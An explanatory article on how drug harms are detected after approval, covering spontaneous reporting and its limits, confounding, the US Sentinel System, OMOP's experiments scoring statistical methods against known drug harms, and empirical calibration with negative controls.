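# The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership and the FDA Sentinel Network

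## How drug harms are found after approval, and why two programs were set up

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) and the Sentinel System are American programs for finding the harms of medicines in existing health records. OMOP ran from 2008 to 2013 and tested how well different statistical methods identify drugs that cause harm. *Learning to Share Health Care Data* (Weeks and Pardee, 2019) lists its founding partners as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug industry's trade association and the foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health. Sentinel belongs to the FDA, which uses it to investigate safety questions about particular products in the records of many organizations at once.

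Those organizations are mostly health insurers and health systems. The maker of a drug knows how much of it has gone out of the door, but not, as a rule, who took it or what happened to them afterwards. The FDA's list of collaborators in Sentinel's Operations Center, the body that sends out the queries and combines the answers, includes the insurers Aetna and Humana, several regional arms of Kaiser Permanente, the hospital chain HCA, a few health data companies and a number of universities. It includes no drug manufacturer. (AI developers are in a different position, since each holds the logs of its own product's use. That limits how directly the drug precedent carries over.)

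### What trials before approval miss

A company must test a new drug in clinical trials before selling it, but those trials include far fewer people than will later take the drug. For medicines meant for long-term use, the international guideline ICH E1 recommends studying 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total, with at least 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* found that about 80% of new medicines for chronic use in the European Union met these minimums. It also found that the number of patients studied had barely grown since the late 1980s, when the median for successful UK applications was 1,480 people.

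If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has a heart attack, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 500. When the true risk per patient is p, the chance of seeing no event among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches 3. A trial with no events is therefore compatible with a risk as high as 3/n. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data, and the procedure used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies.

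A trial of 1,500 patients could plausibly miss a harm that affects up to 1 in 500 users. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not appearing in such a trial, but would injure about a hundred people once a million had taken the drug. Delayed harms are even harder to detect. With only 100 patients followed for a year, a harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of users and plausibly go unseen.

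Larger trials would help, but the number of patients needed rises quickly as the harm gets rarer. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* puts the number of event-free patients needed to rule out a 1-in-1,000 harm at 3,000 to 5,000, and a 1-in-10,000 harm at 30,000 to 50,000. These figures assume that the event never happens without the drug. Heart attacks and strokes do, so a trial has to show that they happen more often with the drug, which is harder. Even distinguishing a monthly rate of one in ten from one in twenty, a large difference in a very common event, takes 870 patients.

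Besides being too small, trials tend to exclude, or enroll too few of, the people most likely to be harmed: older people, pregnant women, children, and patients with several illnesses.

Substantial safety problems can come to light after a drug is approved. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a new warning to the label, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. Accelerated approval is a fast route that accepts earlier evidence, so the share of drugs with later safety actions is probably higher here than for drugs in general.

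### Reports without a denominator

The traditional way to learn about harms after approval is to wait for spontaneous reports, in which patients, clinicians or companies describe a suspected harm. These reports don't show how many people used the product. The FDA has been processing about 6 million adverse event reports a year across everything it regulates, from vaccines to pet food.

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for adverse event reports, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It replaced FAERS, the main database for drugs since 2012, and it displays reports from VAERS, the vaccine database that the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The databases for medical devices, human foods and tobacco products were due to follow by the end of May. The FDA (2026) said the seven older databases cost about $37 million a year to run,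 and it expected AEMS to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS also publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

The reports are the same kind of evidence as before. On the AEMS page, the FDA warns that many are duplicates or incomplete, that nobody has verified them, that a report does not establish that the product caused the event, and that reports cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs. The last limitation matters most here. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* explains that a user of AEMS can count the reports about a drug but cannot find out how many people took it. A thousand reports might come from ten thousand people taking the drug or from ten million. Without that number, nobody can calculate the rates needed to tell which of two drugs is safer.

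The numerator is also unreliable. The Scientist cites an expert estimate that only about 10% of adverse events reach a reporting system. That share varies, so multiplying the reports by ten does not give a reliable total. Press coverage of a drug brings in more reports, and the increase can look like a new danger. According to the FDA, how long a product has been on the market also affects whether people report an event.

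Manufacturers, who have a legal duty to report, also fall short. PharmTech's *How FDA's New Adverse Event Tool Affects Drug Manufacturers* (2026) describes a letter of March 5, 2026 in which the FDA criticized Novo Nordisk for serious violations in its reporting on semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, and cited three unreported deaths. Medical device reporting has failed on a larger scale. Alyssa Zhou and colleagues examined 6,308 "summary reports", filings that bundle many events together, from July 2019 to June 2025. According to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), 57% of the reports identified no problem with the device or its use, and 55% missed the 30-day deadline. In 423 reports, the manufacturer wrongly entered "1" as the number of events, which left 11,902 events out of the count. The FDA had announced the end of an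 earlier summary program in 2019, but it let the practice continue through exemptions it never made public, according to Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (2026).

Spontaneous reports are still useful. Anyone can submit one about any product, and the reports can raise a suspicion that no researcher had thought to test. They arguably work best for events that almost never happen without a drug causing them, so even a handful of cases can suggest a link. Analysts can also partly make up for not knowing how many people took a drug by using *disproportionality analysis*. If liver failure appears in 5% of the reports on one drug and in 1% of the reports on all others, the fivefold difference is a reason to look closer. But duplicate reports and publicity distort this comparison too, and AEMS does not do the calculation for its users.

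The public mostly sees the raw counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, anti-vaccine groups presented the number of deaths reported to VAERS as the number of people vaccines had killed. VAERS carried disclaimers much like those on AEMS, but in a national survey in August 2022, only about one in four American adults understood that a death reported after vaccination may have nothing to do with the vaccine.

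### Rates, and how they mislead

The alternative is *active surveillance*, which means looking for harms in the records of everyone exposed to a product, without waiting for reports. Two kinds of record make this possible. Claims data are the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to health insurers, and they show diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs. An electronic health record (EHR) holds a doctor's or hospital's clinical notes and test results. The EHR is more detailed, but it may miss what happened to the patient elsewhere. An insurer sees the bills from every provider it pays and knows when each person's coverage began and ended, so it can count the people who took a drug and stayed well.

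An *incidence rate* is the number of new events divided by the time people were at risk, usually measured in person-years. One person followed for two years contributes two person-years. Suppose users of drug A have 30 serious bleeds in 10,000 person-years and users of drug B have 20 in the same time. The rates are 3 and 2 per 1,000 person-years. Dividing the first by the second gives a *relative risk* of 1.5 (strictly a rate ratio, but the two are nearly equal for rare events). Drug A seems to cause 50% more serious bleeds than drug B.

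With so few events, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.64, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference. Ten times as much data with the same rates, 300 bleeds against 200, narrows the interval to between 1.25 and 1.79, and chance is no longer a good explanation. Studies need very large databases for this reason, and the need is far greater for rare harms.

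Now split the larger set of patients by age:

| Age group | Drug A: bleeds / person-years | Drug B: bleeds / person-years | Rate per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 50 / 50,000 | 75 / 75,000 | 1 for both drugs |
| 75 and over | 250 / 50,000 | 125 / 25,000 | 5 for both drugs |
| All | 300 / 100,000 | 200 / 100,000 | 3 for A, 2 for B |

Within each age group, the two drugs have the same bleeding rate. Drug A looked worse only because doctors gave it more often to older patients, who bleed more whatever they take. This is *confounding*, a false or distorted association that arises because people who take a drug differ from those who do not, or from those who take another one. Adding more data does not correct it, and in the example the larger database produced a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

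Age is easy to correct for because every insurer records it, but frailty, smoking and a doctor's hunch about a patient are much harder to find in insurance claims. Observational studies of hormone replacement therapy went wrong in this general way. They suggested that it did no harm to the hearts of postmenopausal women, but large randomized trials later found more cardiovascular events among the women who received it. *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* uses this example to show how misleading observational evidence can be, but also holds that such evidence is especially useful for unexpected, rare or long-term harms. Regulators therefore have to rely on the more fallible kind of study for the harms that trials miss.

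### The mandate of 2007

Congress pushed the FDA toward active surveillance with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007, partly in response to the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx three years earlier over heart attacks and strokes. Section 905 of the Act (*110th Congress Public Law 85*, 2007) gave the government two years to develop methods to access "disparate data sources" and to link and analyze safety data from them. The goal was to include data on at least 25 million patients by July 1, 2010, and at least 100 million by July 1, 2012.

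The government then had one more year to establish working procedures for active surveillance. Under the Act, the system was to use, "as available," federal data such as Medicare and veterans' health system data, private data such as insurance claims and pharmacy purchases, and any other data it needed. Analyses had to be timely and routine, and they could not disclose identifiable information about individuals. The FDA also had to give its analyses of a drug, including the methods, to the drug's manufacturer.

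Congress evidently expected the system to fall short on some questions, since section 905 required complementary approaches where the system could not supply enough information on a priority question. These included ways of assessing safety in groups that trials underrepresent. The Act mentioned files that allow for "pooling" data from different places, but it did not specify whether the records should move to a central store or stay where they were. The FDA is now reconsidering that choice.

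### Two programs

Two efforts grew up around this mandate, and their dates overlap:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2008 | The FDA launches the Sentinel Initiative |
| 2008 | OMOP begins its work on methods |
| 2009 | The Mini-Sentinel pilot begins, with Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute as coordinator |
| 2013 | OMOP ends |
| September 2014 | The FDA begins the move from the pilot to the full system |
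| February 2016 | The full Sentinel System officially launches |

By July 2014 the pilot's database covered more than 178 million people, according to *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*, one of the studies that used it. Fifteen insurers and other record holders took part in that study. Each ran the same analysis on its own records and sent back only summary results.

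Sentinel answered the FDA's questions about whether a particular drug raises the risk of a particular event in particular patients. OMOP studied which statistical methods are reliable for answering such questions from health records. When the FDA investigates a new suspicion, nobody knows the right answer, so the investigation cannot show whether the method behind it works. To test a method, researchers need drugs whose effects they already know, or think they know, and OMOP set out to assemble a set of them. When OMOP's funding ran out, a research network called Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) took over the work. OHDSI has since become one of the collaborators in Sentinel's Innovation Center, which develops new methods for the FDA.

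## OMOP's experiments on known drug harms

The federal government mandated OMOP and the pharmaceutical industry paid for it, according to OHDSI (2021). Because drug makers were funding research into how to detect drug harms, the partnership needed an arrangement that outsiders could trust.

### Who paid and who decided

*Defining a Reference Set to Support Methodological Research in Drug Safety* (Ryan, Schuemie and colleagues) lists 17 drug companies among OMOP's funders, including Pfizer, Merck and Novartis, along with the industry's trade association, PhRMA. The money went to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a nonprofit that raises private funds for medical research, and FNIH managed the project. Work started in late 2008 with two years of research planned, according to the CDC (2009), but lasted about five years.

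Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug center, chaired OMOP's executive board. *Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* (Ryan, 2010) lists nine other members. Two came from the drug industry, a PhRMA vice president and a former chief medical officer of GlaxoSmithKline. The others included a second FDA official, a representative of the National Consumers League, and Richard Platt of Harvard Pilgrim, which was then coordinating the Sentinel pilot. Another 21 people sat on two advisory boards, one for science and one for data, technology and privacy.

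The FDA had the most obvious reason to take part, since nobody knew which methods would work in the system that Congress had ordered. OMOP offered evidence and free software when, as Woodcock said in FNIH's *The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* (2010), budgets were tightening. The FDA's scientific lead for Sentinel was also one of OMOP's investigators, so the agency could learn from the work as it happened. Academic researchers could use a shared laboratory with up to 250 processors and several large databases. The companies' motives are harder to document, but frequent false alarms from a surveillance system would damage the sales of safe drugs, and the companies presumably wanted to know the system's error rate before the FDA relied on it.

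Several rules limited what the funders could do with the results. FNIH promised to make all the findings public, and OMOP released its protocols, software and data model for anyone to use. Scarnecchia, who oversaw the laboratory as executive director, writes in *Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* (2011) that it accepted only research on methods and that its work went into the public domain, so a company could not have used it to investigate a rival's drug in private.

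Company employees still did much of the science. Patrick Ryan, who presented many of the early results, worked for GlaxoSmithKline and later for Janssen, a part of Johnson & Johnson. Another investigator, Paul Stang, also worked for Johnson & Johnson. Merck, GlaxoSmithKline and Eli Lilly helped supply the methods being tested. FNIH sponsored the journal supplement that carried the main results of 2013 and had earlier paid the supplement's guest editor to review an OMOP protocol. The researchers disclosed all of this. Outsiders who doubted their independence could check the code, or repeat the analysis if they could get the data.

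### Scoring a method against known answers

Statisticians and epidemiologists had many ways to analyze health records, but little theory for choosing among them for databases of this size. In *Learning from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP)*, Ryan and Madigan (2010) proposed testing a wide range of methods on questions with known answers and counting the mistakes.

OMOP's researchers began with a grid of ten drugs or drug classes and ten outcomes. Experts searched the literature and picked nine combinations as *positive controls*, pairs in which experts accept that the drug causes the harm. These included angioedema, a sudden swelling under the skin, in people taking ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure, and bleeding in people taking the blood thinner warfarin. The team also chose 44 *negative controls*, pairs with no accepted causal link, such as beta blockers and hip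 fracture. Two more combinations were known benefits. The team left out the rest of the grid, in some cases because the drug's label mentioned the outcome, which made the answer doubtful.

The researchers tested each method on the 53 harms and non-harms, estimating a relative risk and a confidence interval for each drug-outcome pair in each database. They then averaged each pair's results across databases using a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between databases. If the whole 95% confidence interval was above 1, they counted the result as an alarm.

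Ryan (2011), in *Establishing Operating Characteristics of Active Surveillance Approaches*, reports how well one method, the high-dimensional propensity score, performed. This method searches each patient's past diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures for anything that predicts who gets the drug. It then compares users and non-users who had a similar chance of getting the drug, which should remove much of the confounding.

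| | Real harm (9 pairs) | No harm (44 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5 | 8 |
| No alarm | 4 | 36 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real harms that set off an alarm, here 5 of 9, or 56%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-harms that set off an alarm, here 8 of 44, or 18%. Only five of the 13 alarms were correct. The method was right about 41 of the 53 pairs, or 77%, but a method that never raised an alarm would have been right about 44.

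The method had access to ten large databases, yet the four harms it missed included bleeding from warfarin, the drug's best-known danger.

Both rates depend on the threshold researchers set for an alarm. Suppose a method estimates relative risks of 3.0 and 1.4 for two harmful drugs, and 1.8, 1.1 and 0.9 for three harmless ones. With a threshold of 2, it flags one of the harmful drugs and none of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 1.2, it flags both harmful drugs and one of the harmless ones.

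The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures a method's performance without requiring a choice of bar. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible bar, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harm scores higher than a randomly chosen non-harm. In the example, the harmful drug scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a harmful drug with a harmless one, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect method scores 1 and coin tossing scores 0.5. Ryan and Madigan pointed out that the measure is weakened because much of the area comes from bars set so low that the false positive rate would be unrealistically high.

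### The 53-pair experiment

OMOP ran this test on ten databases. They covered more than 200 million people, according to Ryan and Madigan's *Lessons learned, Current Activities, and Anticipated Needs for Methods Research and Development* (2011). The databases held insurance claims from private plans, Medicare and Medicaid, and electronic records from doctors' offices, hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The team presented its results in 2011 and published them in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2012.

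Ryan's 2011 presentation lists 13 methods. Some adapt the disproportionality analysis that regulators use on spontaneous reports. Others start with people who took a drug and count their later events, and others start with people who had an event and look back at their prescriptions. Two are designed to test the data repeatedly as they accumulate. Each method has settings, such as how long after a prescription an event still counts, and together the 13 methods had 1,172 combinations of settings.

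At the conventional significance threshold of p < 0.05, every method had a false positive rate above 15%. If chance were the only source of error, a 95% interval would lie wholly above the true value 2.5% of the time, so about one of the 44 non-harms should have produced a false alarm. The high-dimensional propensity score produced eight false alarms, even though it had the highest AUC of any method compared, at 0.77. The lowest AUC was 0.58, not much better than guessing.

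These scores overstate the methods' performance, because the comparison used each method's best-performing settings. Even so, at a threshold low enough to detect half of the real harms, the methods also flagged between 16% and 30% of the non-harms. With the false positive rate held to 10%, they detected between 9% and 33% of the real harms.

A regulator who screened many drugs this way would get mostly false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 drug-outcome pairs were real harms, a method with 50% sensitivity and a 16% false positive rate, the lowest in the range, would flag 25 of the harms and 152 of the other 950 pairs. About six in seven investigations would be wasted.

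The test included only nine real harms, so detecting one more or one fewer changes a method's sensitivity by 11 percentage points. That's too coarse to show which method is best, and Ryan concluded that no method clearly was. The high false positive rates are more reliable, since they were measured on 44 pairs and appeared with every method.

Small choices in the design of a study could change its result. When Ryan and Madigan varied the settings of the high-dimensional propensity score, the relative risk of aplastic anemia (a failure of the bone marrow) for benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) ranged from 0.76 to 2.70. A researcher could have reported that the drugs seemed to protect people or that they nearly tripled the risk. For bisphosphonates, which strengthen bones, the result depended on which events the analysis counted, and either choice is easy to defend. The relative risk of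 the same disease was a significant 1.25 when the analysis counted every event after the first prescription, but 1 when it counted only events during treatment and the next 30 days.

Agreement between methods was also a poor guide to whether a drug caused harm. For antibiotics and acute kidney failure, a negative control, the relative risks were similar across methods and databases but wrong. The timing of the events was a better guide. Among people who took ACE inhibitors, few cases of angioedema came before the first prescription, and the largest share came within 20 days after it. Kidney failure, by contrast, was common both before and after people started antibiotics, as one would expect if very sick patients tend to get both kidney failure and antibiotics, whether or not the drugs do any harm.

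Small effects were the hardest to judge. Ryan and Madigan used the experiment to calculate how much a given result should change someone's mind about whether a drug causes harm, and found relative risks below 2 "largely uninformative". A 50% increase in the risk of serious bleeding falls in that range, as would many harms that matter to public health because the event is common. The team later found much the same in artificial data containing harms of a known size. *Evaluating performance of risk identification methods through a large-scale simulation* (Ryan and Schuemie, 2013) reported that every type of study had an AUC above 0.90 when the true relative risk was 2 or more, but that none could separate the harms perfectly below 2.

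OMOP also held a contest to find better methods from outside the project. It generated artificial records for 10 million people, covering 4,000 drugs and 5,000 conditions, and offered cash prizes for finding the true links between the drugs and conditions. More than 60 competitors submitted over 600 entries. Some beat the existing methods, but none by a wide margin, so the high error rates probably did not come from a failure to try the right algorithm.

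### The 399-pair experiment

For its next experiment, the team built a much larger set of test cases, with 165 positive and 234 negative controls, and reduced the outcomes to four: acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (Madigan, Stang and colleagues, 2013) describes the selection criteria. A drug qualified as a positive control for an outcome if its FDA-approved label warned of the outcome, a standard reference book on drug-induced disease named the drug as a cause, and no adequately large study had refuted the link. It qualified as a negative control if the label did not mention the outcome, the book did not name the drug as a cause, and no adequately large study had suggested a link.

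The quality of the answers varied. Ryan and colleagues report that randomized trials supported most of the positive controls for kidney injury and digestive bleeding, but that most of the controls for liver injury and heart attack had support only from published case reports, which are accounts of individual patients. The true size of the effects was also unknown, because published estimates for the same drug differed so much. The reference set could therefore show whether a method ranked harmful drugs above harmless ones, but not whether it measured the size of a harm correctly. Other researchers later disputed some of the answers.

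The team tested seven methods in 1,318 versions. The main contest was between three ways of designing a study:

- A *cohort* study compares people who start a drug with similar people who do not, or who start a different one.
- A *case-control* study starts from people who had the event, matches them with people who did not, and compares how many in each group had taken the drug.
- A *self-controlled* study compares each person's risk during exposure with the same person's risk at other times.

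Self-controlled designs are attractive for insurance data because comparing a person's time on and off a drug cancels out unrecorded habits, such as smoking, that usually stay the same in both periods. The comparison does not cancel out anything that changes around the time treatment starts, such as the illness that led to the prescription.

The experiment used five databases, and in all of them, for all four outcomes, some version of a self-controlled design had the best AUC:

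| Database | People (millions) | Kidney injury | Liver injury | Heart attack | Digestive bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance claims | 46.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Doctors' electronic records | 11.2 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Medicaid claims | 10.8 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Medicare supplement claims | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Claims with laboratory results | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

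The perfect score came from the smallest database, where relatively few drugs could have had enough users to be tested. Liver injury mostly had the lowest scores. It's hard to say whether the methods were worse at detecting it or the reference set had more wrong answers for it, since many of the positive controls for liver injury depended on case reports.

Case-control studies did badly, often with an AUC close to 0.5. Cohort studies generally did better than case-control studies but worse than self-controlled designs. This was an uncomfortable result for epidemiologists, who had used case-control studies for decades. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues later published *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies* (2019).

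Madigan and colleagues considered AUCs in this range at least as good as those of diagnostic tests in routine medical use. They also argued that the scores were not inflated like those of a machine-learning program tested on its own training data, because no method had access to the answers. But the researchers did use the answers to pick the best of many versions for each database and outcome, so the methods would probably do worse on a new drug. When they used one fixed version of the most successful design everywhere, the AUC fell by up to 0.10 in all but one case, where it fell further. This suggests that a reported AUC of 0.80 might really be 0.70.

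A method that ranks drugs well can still estimate their risks poorly. The team assumed a true relative risk of 1 for negative controls and checked how often each method's 95% confidence intervals included that value. No method came near 95%. The self-controlled case series, which studies only people who had the event, did best, averaging 76%. Case-control studies averaged 63%. Cohort studies fell below 50%, as did the self-controlled cohort, the design that had the highest AUC in most comparisons. Case-control studies tended to make harmless drugs look dangerous, while cohort studies tended to make them look protective.

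OMOP's researchers blamed bias, which does not shrink as a database grows. They responded with empirical calibration, which adjusts a result using the errors the same method makes on negative controls.

### The same study in different databases

Published studies of drug safety usually rely on a single database. Madigan and colleagues cite a 2012 study that used Tennessee Medicaid records and linked the antibiotic azithromycin to 2.49 times the risk of cardiovascular death, compared with amoxicillin. They ask what other researchers would have found with other data.

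In *Evaluating the Impact of Database Heterogeneity on Observational Study Results*, Madigan, Ryan and colleagues (2013) had already tested the original 53 pairs in OMOP's ten databases, keeping the study design the same and changing only the database. With a cohort design, 11 pairs showed a statistically significant increase in risk in one database and a statistically significant decrease in another. With a self-controlled case series, 19 pairs did. Only nine pairs with the cohort design and five with the self-controlled one gave results that agreed in both direction and significance across the databases.

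If none of the drugs had any effect and the confidence intervals were accurate, chance alone would produce significant results in both directions across the ten databases for two or three of the 53 pairs. The actual numbers are several times higher. Real differences between patients may explain some of the excess. The average age was 31 in the private insurance database and 73 in the Medicare one, and a drug may well be more dangerous at 73. But few drugs are likely to cause an injury in one insured population and prevent it in another, so most of the reversals are probably due to bias that differs between databases.

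The self-controlled design produced more contradictions than the cohort design, even though self-controlled studies did well in the larger experiment. This may be partly due to precision, since a design with narrower confidence intervals will produce more statistically significant results, including more wrong ones.

Databases still disagreed in later data. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* compared 2,570 drug and outcome combinations across four databases. Only 58% showed little variation between databases beyond chance, but this rose to 83% after calibration.

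These findings give surveillance networks a reason to run each analysis in several databases and to look at the separate results before averaging them. A significant harm in one database and a significant benefit in another can average out to no effect, which would reassure someone who saw only the average.

### Central and distributed access

OMOP also had to find out whether the holders of health records would let anyone use them. It asked 21 organizations which arrangements they would accept, and Ryan reported the answers to a Sentinel workshop in January 2010:

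| Arrangement | Organizations willing | People covered (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Give OMOP a copy for its central computers | 7 | 297 |
| Let OMOP's researchers query the records through the firewall | 4 | 252 |
| Have own staff run OMOP's programs on records in a common format | 17 | 470 |
| Have own staff develop and run their own programs | 19 | 413 |

The organizations strongly preferred to keep their records on their own systems. They were even less willing to let outsiders in through the firewall than to hand over a copy. Yet the seven organizations willing to supply copies held records on 297 million people, far above the 100 million that Congress had demanded, so the FDA could have found enough records for either kind of system. The totals must count many people more than once, since 470 million is more than the population of the United States.

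OMOP built both a central laboratory and a distributed network. The laboratory held five databases with the names removed, and researchers there analyzed each one separately. Another five databases stayed with their holders, including the insurer Humana and the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose staff ran the analyses and sent back summary results. One team was responsible for the quality of the data and analysis in the laboratory, while each partner in the network was responsible for its own.

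Both arrangements depended on a *common data model*, a shared table layout and coding scheme that lets one program run on many databases. Insurers and hospitals store the same facts in different tables and under different codes, and Overhage, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *Validation of a common data model for active safety surveillance research*, saw this variation as an obstacle to analyzing the databases systematically. Ryan and Madigan found similar results whichever of three standard medical vocabularies they used, although translating between coding schemes could in principle have introduced errors. The design of the study and the choice of database affected the results far more. They concluded that a central system, a distributed one or a mixture of the two was feasible.

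The central laboratory was more convenient for research than the distributed network. All five databases in the 399-pair experiment came from the central laboratory. Running 1,318 versions of seven methods on 399 pairs in five databases could produce up to 2.6 million estimates, and an insurer's staff probably wouldn't agree to do that much work voluntarily. A distributed network seems better suited to a regulator with a few well-defined questions than to researchers who want to test many methods.

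### After the money ran out

In January 2011, Scarnecchia listed more varied funding as one of OMOP's aims, with money from government, health insurers and technology companies as well as drug makers, but the project ended two years later. According to FNIH, it passed in 2013 to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA's scientific work. The foundation took over the laboratory as part of a program called Innovation in Medical Evidence Development and Surveillance.

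The researchers took the common data model to OHDSI. OHDSI (2024) says it is unusual for a large funded project to outlive its funding. OHDSI's members have kept running experiments that follow OMOP's design. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, for example, tested 25 variations of methods on six groups of vaccines in four databases and produced 1,380,672 estimates. Its protocol and code are online.

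OMOP promised to make everything public but did not arrange for anyone to maintain its website. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* reports that the project's earlier reports were no longer publicly available there as of June 1, 2022, which made some of the studies harder to reproduce.

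## Correcting for bias with negative controls, and the dispute over OMOP's tests

OMOP's 95% confidence intervals missed the true value so often because a conventional interval allows only for random error, which comes from chance differences in which patients are in the data. It leaves out systematic error, or bias, which comes from confounding, the way patients enter the study and mistakes in the records. More data reduces only the random error. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) point out in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* that bias can even get worse if the extra records are of poorer quality.

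Suppose confounding makes a harmless drug look 10% more dangerous than the drug it is compared with. A study with 100 events in each group will find a statistically significant difference about 10% of the time, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. With 1,000 events per group, this rises to 57%, and with 10,000 a false positive is practically certain. The 95% confidence interval would then typically run from 1.07 to 1.13, which looks like a precise measurement of a small harm.

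In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, bias typically moved the estimates by only about 6%, but ten of the 22 negative controls were still significant at p < 0.00625, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.05.

### How calibration works

One or two negative controls can reveal bias without showing what to do about it. Schuemie and colleagues cite a study of childhood diseases and later multiple sclerosis that included three controls: a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy. Two of the three were significantly associated with multiple sclerosis. This could mean that the whole study was worthless, that only effects larger than those of the controls were real, or that the two associations were due to chance.

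*Empirical calibration* uses dozens of negative controls to measure how large a study's errors usually are. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues introduced it in *Interpreting observational studies* (2013) while working on OMOP. The researchers run the same study on every control and take the natural logarithm of each relative risk, so that "no effect" becomes 0. The true answer for every control is 0, so any other result is an error. The standard error of each estimate shows how much of the scatter chance can explain, and the researchers attribute the rest to bias. They then fit a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the bias. Its mean, m, gives the direction and size of the average bias, and its standard deviation, s, gives how much the bias varies between questions.

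To test a new drug, they compare its estimate with this distribution:

z = (ln RR − m) / √(s² + e²)

Here RR is the drug's estimated relative risk and e is the standard error of its logarithm. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. If m and s are both zero, the formula becomes the ordinary significance test, so using the ordinary test amounts to assuming that the study has no bias.

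A hypothetical drug has a relative risk of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.15. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the ordinary z is 0.405 / 0.15 = 2.70 and p is about 0.007. If the negative controls give m = 0.10 and s = 0.20, the total spread is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25, z falls to (0.405 − 0.10) / 0.25 = 1.22, and p rises to about 0.22. The result first looked very unlikely to be due to chance, but after the correction it is fairly ordinary for a harmless drug studied this way.

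A database a hundred times larger would cut the standard error to 0.015, but the calibrated p-value would still be about 0.13, because s does not shrink with more data. With this much bias, no relative risk between about 0.75 and 1.64 could reach significance, however large the database.

### Published findings that lost significance

Schuemie and colleagues repeated three published analyses in comparable American databases. One linked isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, to liver injury. The other two linked SSRI antidepressants to bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and the team repeated them with only one SSRI, sertraline. All three new estimates were close enough to the originals to support the same conclusions, with p < 0.001. The team then ran each design on negative controls.

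| Analysis | Estimate for the drug (odds or rate ratio) | Negative controls significant before calibration | After calibration | Calibrated p-value for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid and liver injury, cohort | 4.0 | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 0.01 |
| Sertraline and bleeding, case-control | 2.2 | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.71 |
| Sertraline and bleeding, self-controlled | 2.1 | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.84 |

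The case-control design made the average harmless drug appear to multiply the risk of bleeding by about 2.5, so an estimate of 2.2 for sertraline was not unusual. Sertraline could still raise the risk, because a design this biased could not have detected a real doubling. The cohort design had almost no bias on average, but it erred widely in both directions, and isoniazid stood out only because its estimate was so high.

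The team also claimed that at least 54% of the significant findings in the literature would lose significance after calibration. A computer program had collected estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies of medical treatments, and 82% of the estimates were significant. When the researchers assumed a bias with m = 0 and s = 0.25, only 38% remained significant.

The words "at least" are hard to justify. Nobody had run negative controls for those studies, so the researchers had to assume the amount of bias, and they warn in the same paper that a distribution from one database does not apply to another. They described s = 0.25 as their most modest assumption, but in the four analyses that Schuemie's group replicated in 2018, s is between 0.05 and 0.19 for drugs with no effect, although one of the four also had a large average bias. The 54% is better read as an illustration of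 what a plausible amount of bias would do than as a measurement like the results for the 126 negative-control tests in the table.

### Known harms and unknown ones

Calibrating a p-value requires only negative controls, but OMOP's ranking of methods also relied on positive controls. These were mostly well-known harms, while a surveillance system is meant to find harms that nobody knows about yet. In *Zoo or Savannah?* (2014), Norén, Caster and colleagues argue that a method can be good at detecting well-known harms but bad at finding unknown ones. Norén had co-written one of the evaluations in OMOP's larger experiment.

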